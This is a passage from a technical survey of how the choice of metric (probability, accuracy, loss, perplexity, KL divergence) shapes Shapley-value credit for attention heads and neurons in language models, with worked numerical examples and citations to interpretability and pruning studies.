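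Near the top of the curve, a harmful head may be too weak to lower the probability much, even though the probability has plenty of room to fall. If a model gives the right answer a 99% probability, removing a head that subtracts 2 from the logit difference raises that probability by only 0.9 percentage points. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a patching tool that comes with instructions to read a rise in the right token's probability as a sign that the original component was interfering. On prompts that the model already answers confidently, that rise could be very small.

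*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) provides evidence on how well Shapley values work under saturation. The players are words, and the models are classifiers that return probabilities in a single pass. Delaunay planted rules in the question, such as an instruction to class a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained either of two code words. With both words present, deleting one left the probability between 0.97 and 0.999. When Delaunay ranked words by the effect of removing them, code words took only 71% of the top two places. Estimated Shapley values ranked both code words highest in all 28 tests, whether measured in probability or log-odds.

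Interactions were harder to recover. Using the Shapley interaction index, Delaunay checked how often the code words formed the strongest pairs and had the right sign, negative for redundancy and positive for synergy:

| Planted rule | Tests | Recovered in probability | Recovered in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two words is enough | 28 | 82.1% | 100% |
| Any of three words is enough | 28 | 57.1% | 89.3% |
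| Both words are necessary | 26 | 100% | 92.0% |

When any one of three words is enough to bring the probability near 1 and the third is present, changing the other two barely affects the probability, so their interaction almost vanishes. The models really followed the rules that produce these interactions, so a flat end can hide a real interaction as well as create a false one.

### Reasons to use probability

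The last row of Delaunay's results supports using probability. When both code words were necessary, the answer stayed very unlikely without them, and log-odds magnified small fluctuations. A change in probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 is 2.3 units of log-odds but less than a tenth of a percentage point. Giving such a change little weight is an advantage for someone who cares what the model outputs. The same is true of small changes near a probability of 1.

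On ordinary inputs, neither scale was better for every purpose. Delaunay deleted the words with the highest Shapley values and measured how far the model's support for its answer fell. When the values were computed in log-odds, the deletions lowered the answer's log-odds significantly more, but the fall in probability did not differ significantly.

Probability is also closer to what users see. If a model samples its next token without any adjustment, a token's probability is how often it appears. *Rethinking Log Odds* (2022) uses a risk score to illustrate why log-odds are harder to interpret. If a factor adds 1.61 to the log-odds, a reader must work out that this multiplies the odds by five, apply that to their own odds, and convert the result back to a probability. For a person with a 10% risk, the increase is 25.7 percentage points. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley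 Values* (2021) also describes probability as often useful for communicating scientific findings, but shows that features can rank differently in importance under probability than under log-odds.

Kumar and Chandran argue that probability captures changes more effectively, because equal changes in log-odds don't produce equal changes in probability. This is a good argument if probability is the quantity of interest, but the unequal changes are a problem for a researcher who wants to know what a head adds to the residual stream.

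Probability also suits tasks with several acceptable answers. For the task of choosing a later year, Zhang and Nanda summed the probabilities of all acceptable years. This sum is the chance of an acceptable answer, while a sum of logits has no such meaning. Because a probability stays between 0 and 1, no single prompt can dominate an average over many. But credits still aren't comparable across prompts, since the same head can add 46 percentage points on one prompt and 0.6 on another. Subtracting the wrong answer's probability doesn't remove the curve. With two answers the difference is 2p − 1, so every credit and interaction doubles.

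Several recent studies of attention heads took the probability metric from work on function vectors. A function vector combines the average outputs of a few heads, and inserting it can make a model perform a task without examples. Todd and colleagues, who introduced the method, chose heads by how much each one's average output raised the probability of the right answer. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) and *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) all cite that work for the way they score heads. The negation study keeps the ten heads with the largest average increase. Selecting heads this way is sensible for finding those that can induce a task, but it leaves out heads that work against the right answer.

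Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for heads that support the right answer and heads that suppress it in three Pythia models on two rule-learning tasks. The score was the difference between two log probabilities, which equals the logit difference. Across the six combinations of model and task, Wang counted 54 cases of a supporting head and 27 of a suppressing head. In Pythia-410M on one task, removing the supporting group changed the score by −0.25, removing the suppressing group changed it by +0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged. The intact model chose the right label out of two only 54.6% of the time, so many of its probabilities were probably near the steep middle of the curve, where removing the suppressing heads would have noticeably changed the probability too.

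## Accuracy: credit for crossing a threshold

Accuracy on a single prompt can only be 0 or 1, unlike probability, which flattens gradually toward those values. A component therefore gets credit only if adding it changes whether the answer is right. When the heads' effects on the logits are additive, dividing this credit is the same problem as measuring power in a weighted vote.

### Heads as voters

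Take a model with two possible answers and an additive logit difference, as before. Coalition S answers correctly if

(the sum of aᵢ over the components i in S) > −d₀

Each aᵢ works like a number of votes, and −d₀ like the quota a bill needs to pass. Suppose every head helps, and the model is wrong with all of them ablated and right with all of them working. As the heads come on one at a time, the answer changes exactly once, and the head that changes it gets all the credit for that order. A head's Shapley value is therefore the share of orders in which it changes the answer. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed this share as a measure of voting power, now called the Shapley-Shubik power index, in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954).

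A voter's power can differ greatly from its share of the votes. The survey *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) describes a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. Any two members form a majority, so all three have equal power.

The same thing happens with three heads A, B and C that always add 4, 1 and 1 to the logit difference:

| Starting logit difference | Heads needed for the right answer | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C | Answer after removing only A |
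|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Any one | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Right |
| −1.5 | A, or both B and C | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | Right |
| −3.5 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | Wrong |
| −4.5 | A and either B or C | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | Wrong |
| −5.5 | All three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Wrong |

When the logit difference starts at −4.5, adding A crosses the threshold if A comes second or third, which happens in four of the six orders. If A comes first, the next head gets the credit. When the logit difference starts at −5.5, the last head added gets the credit in every order, so a head that adds 1 gets as much credit as a head that adds 4. The accuracy credits add up to 1 in every row, while the credits in logit difference are always 4, 1 and 1.

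Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a discrete metric can make real contributors look unimportant, or make one contributor look like the only one that matters because it happened to cross the threshold. Both happen with a starting value of −3.5, where B and C get exactly zero credit.

The table is symmetric because a head that tips the result in one order with a quota of q also tips it in the reverse order with a quota of the total votes minus q. Starting points of −1.5 and −4.5 therefore give the same credits, even though the model can answer correctly without A from −1.5 but not from −4.5.

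A harmful head has a negative number of votes, so it can turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the total starts at −1, and one head adds 3 votes while another subtracts 1, their credits are 1 and 0, which doesn't show that the second head is harmful. If the total starts at −2.5, the credits are ½ and −½. They add up to zero because the model is wrong both with neither head and with both.

With a full vocabulary, the correct token must score higher than every other token. Each comparison is a separate vote with its own quota, and a coalition must win every vote.

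### Averaging over prompts

Averaging accuracy over many prompts smooths the step. If the heads add the same amounts on every prompt, a coalition that adds t in total gets all the prompts with −d₀ below t right. Its mean accuracy is the share of such prompts:

v(S) = F(t)

Here F is the cumulative distribution of −d₀ over the prompts. The curve is steep where many prompts lie close to the threshold and flat where few do, so its shape comes from the dataset.

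If the starting logit differences are spread evenly between −6 and 0, then whichever heads are already working, adding A gets another 4/6 of the prompts right, and adding B or C gets another 1/6 right. The credits are then 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, exactly proportional to the heads' effects on the logit difference. Napel mentions a related result for another measure of voting power, the normalized Penrose-Banzhaf index, which matches the voters' weights exactly if the quota is drawn uniformly at random between half the votes and all of them.

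Real prompts need not be spread evenly. If the values of −d₀ follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, then F is a logistic curve, and mean accuracy bends like a probability. Other mixtures can distort the credits further. Here are two datasets made from the same two kinds of prompt:

| Share of prompts starting at −3.5 | Share starting at −5.5 | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
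|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.867 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.467 | 0.267 | 0.267 |

Head A gets 13 times as much credit as head B on one dataset and less than twice as much on the other, even though every head behaves the same way on both. Researchers who use accuracy to measure credit should therefore also report the distribution of logit differences.

Prompts with the same result in the fully ablated and full models add nothing to the total Shapley credit. On the IOI task, GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts. If the ablated model picked between the two names at random, it would be right about half the time, and the credits would sum to only about 49 percentage points.

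Having many heads can also bring credit closer to proportionality, even on a single prompt. According to Napel, the ratio of two voters' power approaches the ratio of their votes as a voting body grows, provided that each voter's share becomes negligible and certain other conditions hold. Without these conditions, the ratios may not converge. For example, if one voter has 1 vote, all the others have 2, and a simple majority wins, the small voter has no power when the total number of voters is even and as much as anyone else when it is odd. GPT-2 small may not meet the negligible-share condition on the IOI task, where a few name movers and S-inhibition heads account for much of the performance.

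### Zeros and sampling noise

Credits are hard to estimate when the metric changes in steps. If 144 identical heads all help on a prompt, each order of the heads gives a credit of 1 to one head and 0 to the other 143. Every head's true credit is 1/144, but after 100 random orders, about half the heads would still have an estimate of zero.

Using many prompts reduces this problem but adds noise from the choice of prompts. With 512 prompts, the smallest possible change in accuracy is about 0.2 percentage points. If adding a head corrects ten answers and spoils five, accuracy rises by about 1 point, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. If accuracy doesn't change, the head might do nothing, its effects might be too small to change any answers, or its gains and losses might cancel.

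Accuracy thresholds may also explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly once language models reach a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), attribute this mainly to the metrics. More than 92% of the claimed cases on the benchmark BIG-Bench appeared under just two metrics, both of which score an answer as right or wrong. On arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models improved smoothly when scored by the number of wrong digits, and with more test questions, even small models had above-chance accuracy. Later evidence is mixed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) still found a tipping point on two exam benchmarks when it used continuous metrics, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that performance still fell into two separate clusters under a continuous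 metric. But a reanalysis described in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Likewise, when component credits are based on accuracy, a jump can come from a small or a large change in the logits, and a continuous metric is needed to distinguish the two.

### Finding components to remove

Accuracy has been a common score in Shapley studies that aim to remove components. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) treated the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, as players. Each filter detects one pattern across an image. The study replaced each ablated filter's output with its mean and scored each coalition by its accuracy on a random batch of images.

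To reduce computation, they stopped removing filters when accuracy fell below a set level and counted the remaining contributions as zero. They also stopped sampling a filter once it was clearly inside or outside the top 100. Stopping the removals early makes sense when a damaged network gets nearly everything wrong, because removing more filters then barely changes accuracy. It would miss more on easy prompts, like those that start at −0.5 in the table above, where the first head added gets all the credit.

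Most of the values were close to zero. This is weak evidence that only a few filters matter, because dividing 74% accuracy equally among 17,216 filters would give each one 0.004 percentage points, or about one image in 25,000. The removal tests are much stronger evidence. Removing the top 10 filters lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect.

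Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that made the network easy to fool with tiny changes to an image. Their score was the success rate of these attacks minus the accuracy on unaltered images. The credit filters received under this score had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with their credit under ordinary accuracy. Removing the 16 highest-ranked filters cut the attacks' success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74% to 67%. The changed network remained vulnerable to new attacks designed against it.

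Held and Yang adapted the method to the heads of a multilingual model, XLM-R. They fine-tuned it on English data to decide whether one sentence follows from another and, as a second task, to label words with their parts of speech. For each language, the score was accuracy on 512 examples minus the accuracy with every head removed. They then removed the heads whose credits were negative with high statistical confidence, without retraining.

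On the inference task, removing between four and nine heads raised accuracy in all 15 languages, by 1.6 points on average. One head in layer 6 had a positive credit for Swahili and a strongly negative one for every other language. On part-of-speech labeling, accuracy rose in six of 13 languages. The largest gain was in Chinese, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing 18 random heads raised it to 55.3%, so about two fifths of the gain didn't depend on choosing the right heads.

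In the other seven languages, including English, they found no harmful heads for part-of-speech labeling. The threshold may partly explain this. The group includes all five languages with an initial accuracy above 88%, but only two of the eight with lower accuracy. When a model gets most answers right by a wide margin, a head can lower the right label's logit without changing many answers. The pattern could also arise because heads trained on English interfere more in languages the model handles badly.

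The paper's confidence test also makes weak effects hard to detect. With its settings, the upper bound on a head's credit is at least 10.2/t above the estimate after t samples, so a head with an estimated credit of −1 point would need more than 1,000 samples to count as harmful. Even with the shortcuts, the calculation took about 100 times as much computation as a gradient-based method.

### Grammar and whole layers

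Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, used accuracy credits to test whether related grammatical rules depend on the same heads. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, two English models with 144 heads each, on 67 constructions from the BLiMP collection. Each example pairs a grammatical sentence, such as "Many girls insulted themselves", with an ungrammatical one, and a classifier on top of the model has to tell them apart. The score for each construction was the classifier's accuracy on 100 pairs.

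Each construction had a list of 144 credits, and for each model an algorithm sorted these lists into ten clusters. Six clusters largely matched between the models, and several corresponded to categories that linguists use, such as rules about what "himself" can refer to. For the BERT versions of these six, Fekete and Bjerva removed the ten heads with the highest credits for one construction and tested the model on the other constructions. In three of the six, accuracy fell significantly more for constructions in the same cluster than for those outside it. Only two of 125 random clusters showed such a difference.

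These results suggest that related constructions share some heads, but the clusters are less certain, especially for BERT. When Fekete and Bjerva reran the clustering algorithm on the same credits, the new clusters had an average purity of 0.50 for BERT and 0.77 for RoBERTa, where 1 means a perfect match and random clusters scored about 0.28. One BERT cluster held 25 constructions from nine categories. Fekete and Bjerva suggest that RoBERTa distinguishes constructions better because it had more training data. Noise is another possible reason, since one sentence pair changes accuracy by a full percentage point.

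Other studies divide credit among entire layers. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) removed at most four layers at a time, because performance falls to chance when many are missing. According to the paper, this inflates the credits but keeps their order accurate. That would be true, apart from possible ties, if the layers' effects were additive, but it isn't guaranteed when layers can stand in for one another. A layer with four backups could look useless because the method never removes all five.

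*Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) explains its method in terms of accuracy but scores coalitions by 1 divided by perplexity. That score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens, so it changes continuously. The paper assumes that a model with no layers scores zero instead of measuring it. An error in that assumption would shift all the credits by the same amount and leave their order unchanged.

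*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) used a pairwise approximation to estimate Shapley values for the 704 heads of TinyLlama on 500 math problems. The most important heads were in layers 8 to 16. Keeping only interactions between pairs would be risky with accuracy as the score. For heads A, B and C starting from −5.5, the only nonzero Harsanyi dividend is for all three together, so a pairwise approximation would give every head zero. From −4.5, it would give them credits of 1, ½ and ½, which add up to 2 instead of 1.

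### What pruning can validate

If removing the highest-ranked components does much more damage than removing random ones, the ranking has identified components that the model needs. The evidence is stronger if the ranking also outperforms other methods. Ghorbani and Zou reduced Inception-v3 to random guessing by removing the 30 filters with the highest Shapley values, but they had to remove twice as many when they ranked filters with a leading gradient-based method.

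Pruning doesn't validate the sizes of the credits, because removing heads with equal credits can have very different effects. In the three-head example, the effects differ this way between starts of −0.5 and −5.5.

A fall in accuracy also doesn't show what a component does. Fekete and Bjerva replaced the outputs of removed heads with zeros, and they caution that the model doesn't normally process such values, so a head's importance is hard to separate from the damage done by the zeros. A component can even get credit for changing which answer a damaged model gives by default. In an appendix, Ghorbani and Zou removed filters from a network that classifies faces as male or female, using test images split 60 to 40 between the two classes. As they removed more filters, accuracy dropped sharply from 60% to 40%, as it would if the network switched from always giving one answer to always giving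 the other. A filter that caused such a switch would get 20 points of credit for that order of removal without helping the network recognize anything.

If removing the heads with negative credit improves accuracy on new examples, and does so more than removing random heads, that is good evidence that those heads lowered accuracy on the target task. The improvement doesn't show that the positive and zero credits are correct.

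### Reasons to use accuracy

Accuracy is often what people care about. Someone who wants a model to label more words correctly gains little from a head that makes right answers more confident without correcting any wrong ones. The same is true of a lender that only approves or rejects loans. In another experiment, Ghorbani and Zou scored a face classifier by its accuracy on a set of faces balanced by gender and skin color, then removed the filters with the most negative credits. Accuracy for Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%. The credits and the improvement came from the same collection of faces, so the gain could be smaller on other faces.

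Accuracy also works for tasks with no obvious wrong token to subtract and, like probability, keeps any one prompt from dominating the average. Held and Yang point out that Shapley values, unlike gradients, don't need a differentiable score, so researchers can use the evaluation metric as it is. Shapley values are also linear in the score, so Ghorbani and Zou give the example of hospitals that can't share patient data but could each calculate credits on their own test cases and average them.

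Recent work still defines important heads by accuracy. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the set of heads whose removal lowers a task's accuracy the most, and calls a head task-specific if removing it does little harm to other tasks. Accuracy directly measures the effect of interest here, although the method does not use Shapley values.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous metrics for exploring a model but consider discrete ones a good fit for confirming a finished hypothesis. At that stage, the question is whether a proposed circuit can do the task, and they expect all the metrics to agree. If a circuit keeps the full model's accuracy but loses most of its logit difference, it may fail on harder prompts than those tested.

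## Loss: when a few tokens decide the total

Loss (in nats, if the logarithm is natural) rises without limit as the right token's probability falls toward zero, whereas accuracy counts a wrong answer the same whether the right token had a probability of 40% or one in a million. Researchers usually average loss over every token in a large sample of text, so a few tokens where ablating a component greatly raises the loss can account for most of its credit.

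### Flat at one end only

With two possible answers, the slope of the right answer's probability p against the logit difference d is p(1 − p). The slope of log p against p is 1/p. Multiplying the two gives

d(log p)/dd = (1/p) · p(1 − p) = 1 − p

The slope is therefore the probability of the wrong answer. It is nearly 1 when the model is confidently wrong, ½ when the model is undecided, and nearly 0 when the model is confidently right. A component that always adds 2 to the logit difference has these effects:

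| Logit difference | Fall in loss (nats) | Gain in percentage points of probability |
|---|---|---|
| −7 to −5 | 1.99 | 0.6 |
| −5 to −3 | 1.96 | 4.1 |
| −3 to −1 | 1.74 | 22.2 |
| −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 46.2 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.26 | 22.2 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.04 | 4.1 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.01 | 0.6 |

Probability hardly changes at either end of the table, but loss levels off only at the bottom. Loss credits here measure the reduction in loss, so helpful heads get positive numbers. If two heads each add 2 to a logit difference that starts at −5, each gets a credit of 1.85 nats, but if it starts at +1, each gets only 0.15. With probability as the metric, each head gets 0.131 in both cases. Averaging loss credits over prompts of mixed difficulty therefore gives much more weight to the hard prompts.

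Loss changes steeply when the correct token's probability is low, which makes it useful for finding harmful heads. In Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiment, the probability of "Mary" started at only 0.03, so a negative name mover had little room to lower it. But a fall from 0.03 to 0.003 would add 2.3 nats to the loss. When the probability is high, loss changes less and can miss both helpful and harmful heads. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with GPT-2 medium and the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", where the log probability of the answer levels off after layer 17. They still consider log probability a good metric in general.

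With a full vocabulary, the slope of log p(c) is 1 − p(c) with respect to the correct token's logit and −p(w) with respect to the logit of a wrong token w. Taking the logarithm divides both slopes of p(c) by p(c), so their ratio stays the same, about 37 to 1 on a typical IOI prompt.

### An average of credits

Suppose a text has T tokens, and let vₜ(S) be the log probability of the correct token t when only coalition S works. The mean score is

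v(S) = (1/T) Σₜ vₜ(S)

By linearity, component i's credit is

φᵢ(v) = (1/T) Σₜ φᵢ(vₜ)

The credit for mean loss is exactly the mean of the credits for individual tokens. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) states the same result for a model's inputs. Its method, SAGE, calculates Shapley values for the expected loss directly, and these equal the average of the Shapley values for each example's loss. For internal components, calculating the token credits needs no extra forward passes, because one run on a document gives the loss at every position. A researcher only has to store each token's loss before averaging.

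A few tokens can account for most of a change in average loss. In an invented example with 1,000 tokens, the intact model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 on each. Ablating head A raises the loss by 0.01 nats on each of 990 tokens, and ablating head B raises it by 5 nats on each of the other 10. No token depends on both heads, so each head's Shapley value equals the increase in loss from ablating it.

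| Metric | Credit to A | Credit to B | B's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 990 × 0.01 / 1,000 = 0.0099 | 10 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.0500 | 83% |
| Mean logit difference, two answers | 0.0197 | 0.0569 | 74% |
| Mean probability | 0.0049 | 0.0050 | 50% |

A 5-nat increase in loss lowers a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.003, while a 0.01-nat increase lowers it from 0.5 to 0.495. If ten tokens have the large increase and 990 have the small one, the two groups contribute almost equally to the change in mean probability, but the ten tokens, 1% of the total, supply 83% of the efficiency sum for mean loss. The logit difference is also unbounded, so a few tokens can dominate it too.

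Credits like B's are hard to estimate from a small sample. If one token in a hundred depends on B, a random sample of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and B's estimated credit would then be zero. With two such tokens, the estimate would be 0.10, twice the true value.

### How concentrated the damage is in real models

Direct measurements of how ablation damage spreads across tokens are scarce. Most studies report a mean over tokens, or compare components with each other.

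The closest evidence on individual heads comes from Rushing and Nanda, who examined only the top 2% of tokens for each head because they had found its significant direct effects to be sparse. They also plotted the effects of ablation on 5,000 separate tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. The effects varied widely, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction. But these measurements are in logits, and a large change in the logits adds little to the loss if the model remains nearly certain of the right token. Increases in loss could therefore be more or less concentrated in a few tokens than the changes in logits are.

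*Emergent Specialization* (2025) fixed single neurons of Pythia models at their mean values and averaged the absolute change in loss. Most neurons had effects near zero, while a small group strongly influenced rare tokens. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) ranked neurons by influence and found a smooth power-law decline for common tokens. For rare tokens, the ranking began with a plateau of especially influential neurons. Both results describe how influence is concentrated across neurons. They make specialists like head B plausible, but neither measures how much of a neuron's total effect comes from a few tokens.

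Indirect evidence comes from entropy, the average loss a model would have on tokens drawn from its own predictions. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that in step-by-step reasoning text, 50.64% of tokens had an entropy below 0.01 and only 20% had one above 0.672. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar skew in two collections of mathematical reasoning, where the top 0.5% of tokens have entropies above about 1.55 in one and 1.60 in the other.

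Because the loss has slope 1 − p, removing a head changes it little when the model is already confident in the correct answer. With two possible answers, an entropy of 0.01 means the model gives one of them a probability of about 99.9%. If that answer is correct, removing a head that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the loss by only 0.008 nats. On a token where the probability is 50%, removing the same head raises it by 1.43 nats, about 170 times as much. Even a head that adds the same amount to the logit difference on every token would therefore get most of its credit from the uncertain tokens in such text. Credit may be spread more widely on ordinary web text. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's predictions on the web collection FineWeb and found widely scattered values, with a non-negligible number above 5.

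On narrow tasks, the damage can be quite even. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, tested three published circuits by replacing everything outside them with activations from random altered prompts. They compared the circuit's output with the full model's on a million pairs of prompts per task, using the KL divergence:

| Task | Mean | Median | 99th percentile | Maximum |
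|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 5.12 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Choosing a later year | 2.09 | 2.07 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Completing Python documentation | 3.91 | 3.66 | 8.03 | 12.07 |

Given these figures, the worst 1% of IOI pairs must account for between 1.8% and 2.8% of the total divergence, compared with 83% in the invented example. However, the prompts in each task follow one template, and the ablations removed many components at once. Removing one specialized head from a model running on ordinary text could distribute the divergence much less evenly.

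### Perplexity

Perplexity is the exponential of mean loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity ranks coalitions in the same order as mean loss, but its Shapley credits, unlike those for mean loss, are not averages over tokens.

Suppose two heads act on entirely different tokens. Mean loss is 4 with both ablated, and restoring either head lowers it by 1 whether or not the other is present, so the heads don't interact in mean loss. Perplexity is 54.6 with neither head, 20.1 with only one and 7.4 with both. The first head restored lowers perplexity by 34.5 and the second by 12.7, so the heads look partly redundant even though they affect different tokens.

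Perplexity also gives more weight to badly damaged coalitions. A head that lowers the mean loss by 0.1 lowers perplexity by 1.9 if perplexity starts at 20, but by 952 if it starts at 10,000. Since the Shapley formula gives every coalition size equal weight, the credits could come almost entirely from the badly damaged coalitions.

Kangaslahti, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation*, show how much one bad score can matter by comparing two sequences of four models. The log perplexities are 0, 0, 6 and 0 in the first sequence and 0, 3.1, 3.1 and 0 in the second, so the first has the smaller total, 6 against 6.2. After exponentiation, the total is 406 for the first and 46 for the second, because the model with log perplexity 6 contributes 403. Researchers who want to report perplexity can calculate credits from mean loss and give the perplexities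 of the full and fully ablated models separately.

### KL divergence

For coalition S, the KL divergence from the intact model is a sum over every token k in the vocabulary:

KL(S) = Σₖ p_N(k) · log[p_N(k) / p_S(k)]

Here p_N and p_S are the probabilities from the intact model and from coalition S. Kangaslahti and colleagues use the identity that, if the correct tokens were drawn from the intact model's predictions, KL would equal the coalition's expected loss minus the intact model's. KL is therefore averaged across tokens just as loss is, and a few tokens can dominate that average too.

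With two answers, let q be the intact model's probability of the right one. Writing out the sum gives

KL = −log σ(d) + (1 − q)d − H(q)

where H(q) is the intact model's entropy, a constant. The first term is the ordinary loss and the second is a straight line in d. If the heads' effects on d are additive, the straight line adds no interactions, so KL creates exactly the same interactions as loss. It changes only the sizes of the credits. For the earlier heads that add 4 and 1 to a logit difference of −2, the reductions in loss are 1.632 and 0.446, and the reductions in KL are 1.443 and 0.399.

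KL measures departure from the intact model in any direction, so it counts improvements as damage. Suppose the intact model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6. An ablation that raises this to 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.29 nats but produces a KL of 0.105. An ablation that lowers it to 0.4 raises the loss by 0.41 nats but produces a smaller KL, 0.081.

This property is useful because a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can appear to recover the model's full performance, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. KL would reveal the mismatch, which is why Conmy and colleagues proposed it for judging circuits. KL is suited to testing whether a circuit reproduces the model, but loss is better for deciding whether a head helps or hurts, since removing any single component from the intact model can only raise KL or leave it at zero.

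KL can also make a gradual change look abrupt. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved GPT-2 small's activations in small steps along a straight line toward other activations. When they did this in an early layer, the output often stayed nearly constant at first and then changed sharply. KL followed a similar step-like curve when they did this at the last layer, just before the unembedding. Later layers correcting small errors might explain the early-layer result, but no later layers could do so at that point. They suspect that KL itself, or possibly softmax, produces the step, and they used the straight-line distance between final-layer activations for their main results.

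The two-answer formula accounts for the flat start, because the slope of KL against d is σ(d) − q, which is zero at the intact model. If d starts at 3 and removing each of four equally useful heads lowers it by 2, KL rises by 0.17, then 0.91, 1.64 and 1.86. A researcher who saw these increases might conclude that the remaining heads compensated for the loss of the first, as backup name movers do, even though the heads' effects on the logits just add up. The formula has no second flat part, so if the curve levels off again at the top, something else must be the cause. One possibility is the final normalization, which limits how large the logits can become.

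In practice, KL and perplexity often agree about which version of a model is better. Kangaslahti and colleagues started with small models trained to imitate larger ones and replaced layers of the small model with the corresponding layers of the large one. For two small models with six replaceable parts each, they scored all 64 combinations, which form the full set of coalitions for a six-player game. On the same text, the correlation between KL and perplexity was 0.981 for DistilBERT and 0.955 for DistilGPT2. (DistilBERT predicts masked words, so its score was a variant called pseudo-perplexity.)

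They also used each metric to choose which layer to replace next in three larger models. The two metrics gave fairly similar results on classification tasks, but KL was more consistent on text generation tasks. Ranking the layers once, by the effect of replacing each alone, generally gave worse results than recalculating KL after every replacement, so how much replacing a layer changed KL depended on which others they had already replaced. The high correlations describe whole models and don't guarantee similar credits, since a credit depends on score differences between coalitions, which may be small.

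### Medians, clipping and token groups

Several remedies reduce the influence of a few tokens, but some of them change the quantity that the credits divide. In the 1,000-token example, they give these results:

| Method | Head A | Head B | Total | Adds up to the change in mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of token credits | 0.0099 | 0.0500 | 0.0599 | Yes |
| Median of token credits | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 | No |
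| Mean after capping each token's loss at 3 nats | 0.0099 | 0.0231 | 0.0330 | No |

Head B's median effect is zero because ablating it does nothing to the typical token. The median is a reasonable summary if the ten bad tokens are accidents of the ablation method, but a poor one if B is the only head that can copy a telephone number. Shapley values calculated from each coalition's median loss would satisfy efficiency again, but they would sum to the change in median loss instead of mean loss.

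Capping each token's loss also defines a new score. Its credits still average across tokens and add up to the total change in capped loss. The drawback is that capped loss is flat at low probabilities, like the bottom of the probability curve. With a cap of 3 nats, all probabilities below about 5% get the same loss, so a head that lowers them further can go undetected. Capping the credits after they are computed is worse, because the results may not add up to the change in any score.

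*Emergent Specialization* averages absolute changes in loss so that damage on one token doesn't cancel an improvement on another. But the resulting credits don't add up to the change in mean loss, and they don't show whether a neuron helps or hurts.

Token groups keep the original sum. If group g contains a fraction f_g of the tokens, component i's credit is

φᵢ(v) = Σ_g f_g · φᵢ(v_g)

where v_g is the mean score within the group. The groups could be kinds of token, such as numbers, punctuation and ordinary words, or ranges of positions in the text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages on 10,000 web documents and plotted the change in loss for bins of token positions, which can show whether heads matter more once the model has more text to draw on.

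The groups should depend on the text, not on the results. If a researcher selects the tokens with the highest loss in the intact model, almost any disturbance may seem to help, because those predictions were already unusually bad. Groups that are too coarse would not solve the original problem either, since ten tokens can dominate a group just as they can dominate the whole text.

The most informative option is to keep the credit for every token and report how unevenly it is distributed, such as by giving the share of a head's total absolute credit that comes from its top 1% of tokens. That share is about 1% for head A and 100% for head B. This leaves the original sum unchanged and lets readers inspect the tokens themselves. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso inspected their worst cases, they found that the IOI circuit failed most on sentences with romantic objects such as a kiss or a necklace,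 which suggests that heads outside the circuit become active there. A median or a cap could have hidden that pattern.

They argue for reporting high percentiles and the maximum as well as the mean, and calculate how many samples this takes. With 1,049 independent samples, for example, the sample's 99.5th percentile has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile.

### Reasons to use loss

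Language models are trained to reduce their average loss on text, so credit for mean loss divides up the quantity that training improved. Loss can also be computed at every position in any text, without choosing a wrong token for comparison. A researcher who doesn't yet know what a head does can't choose a sensible logit difference for it, but can still find the tokens where removing it raises the loss.

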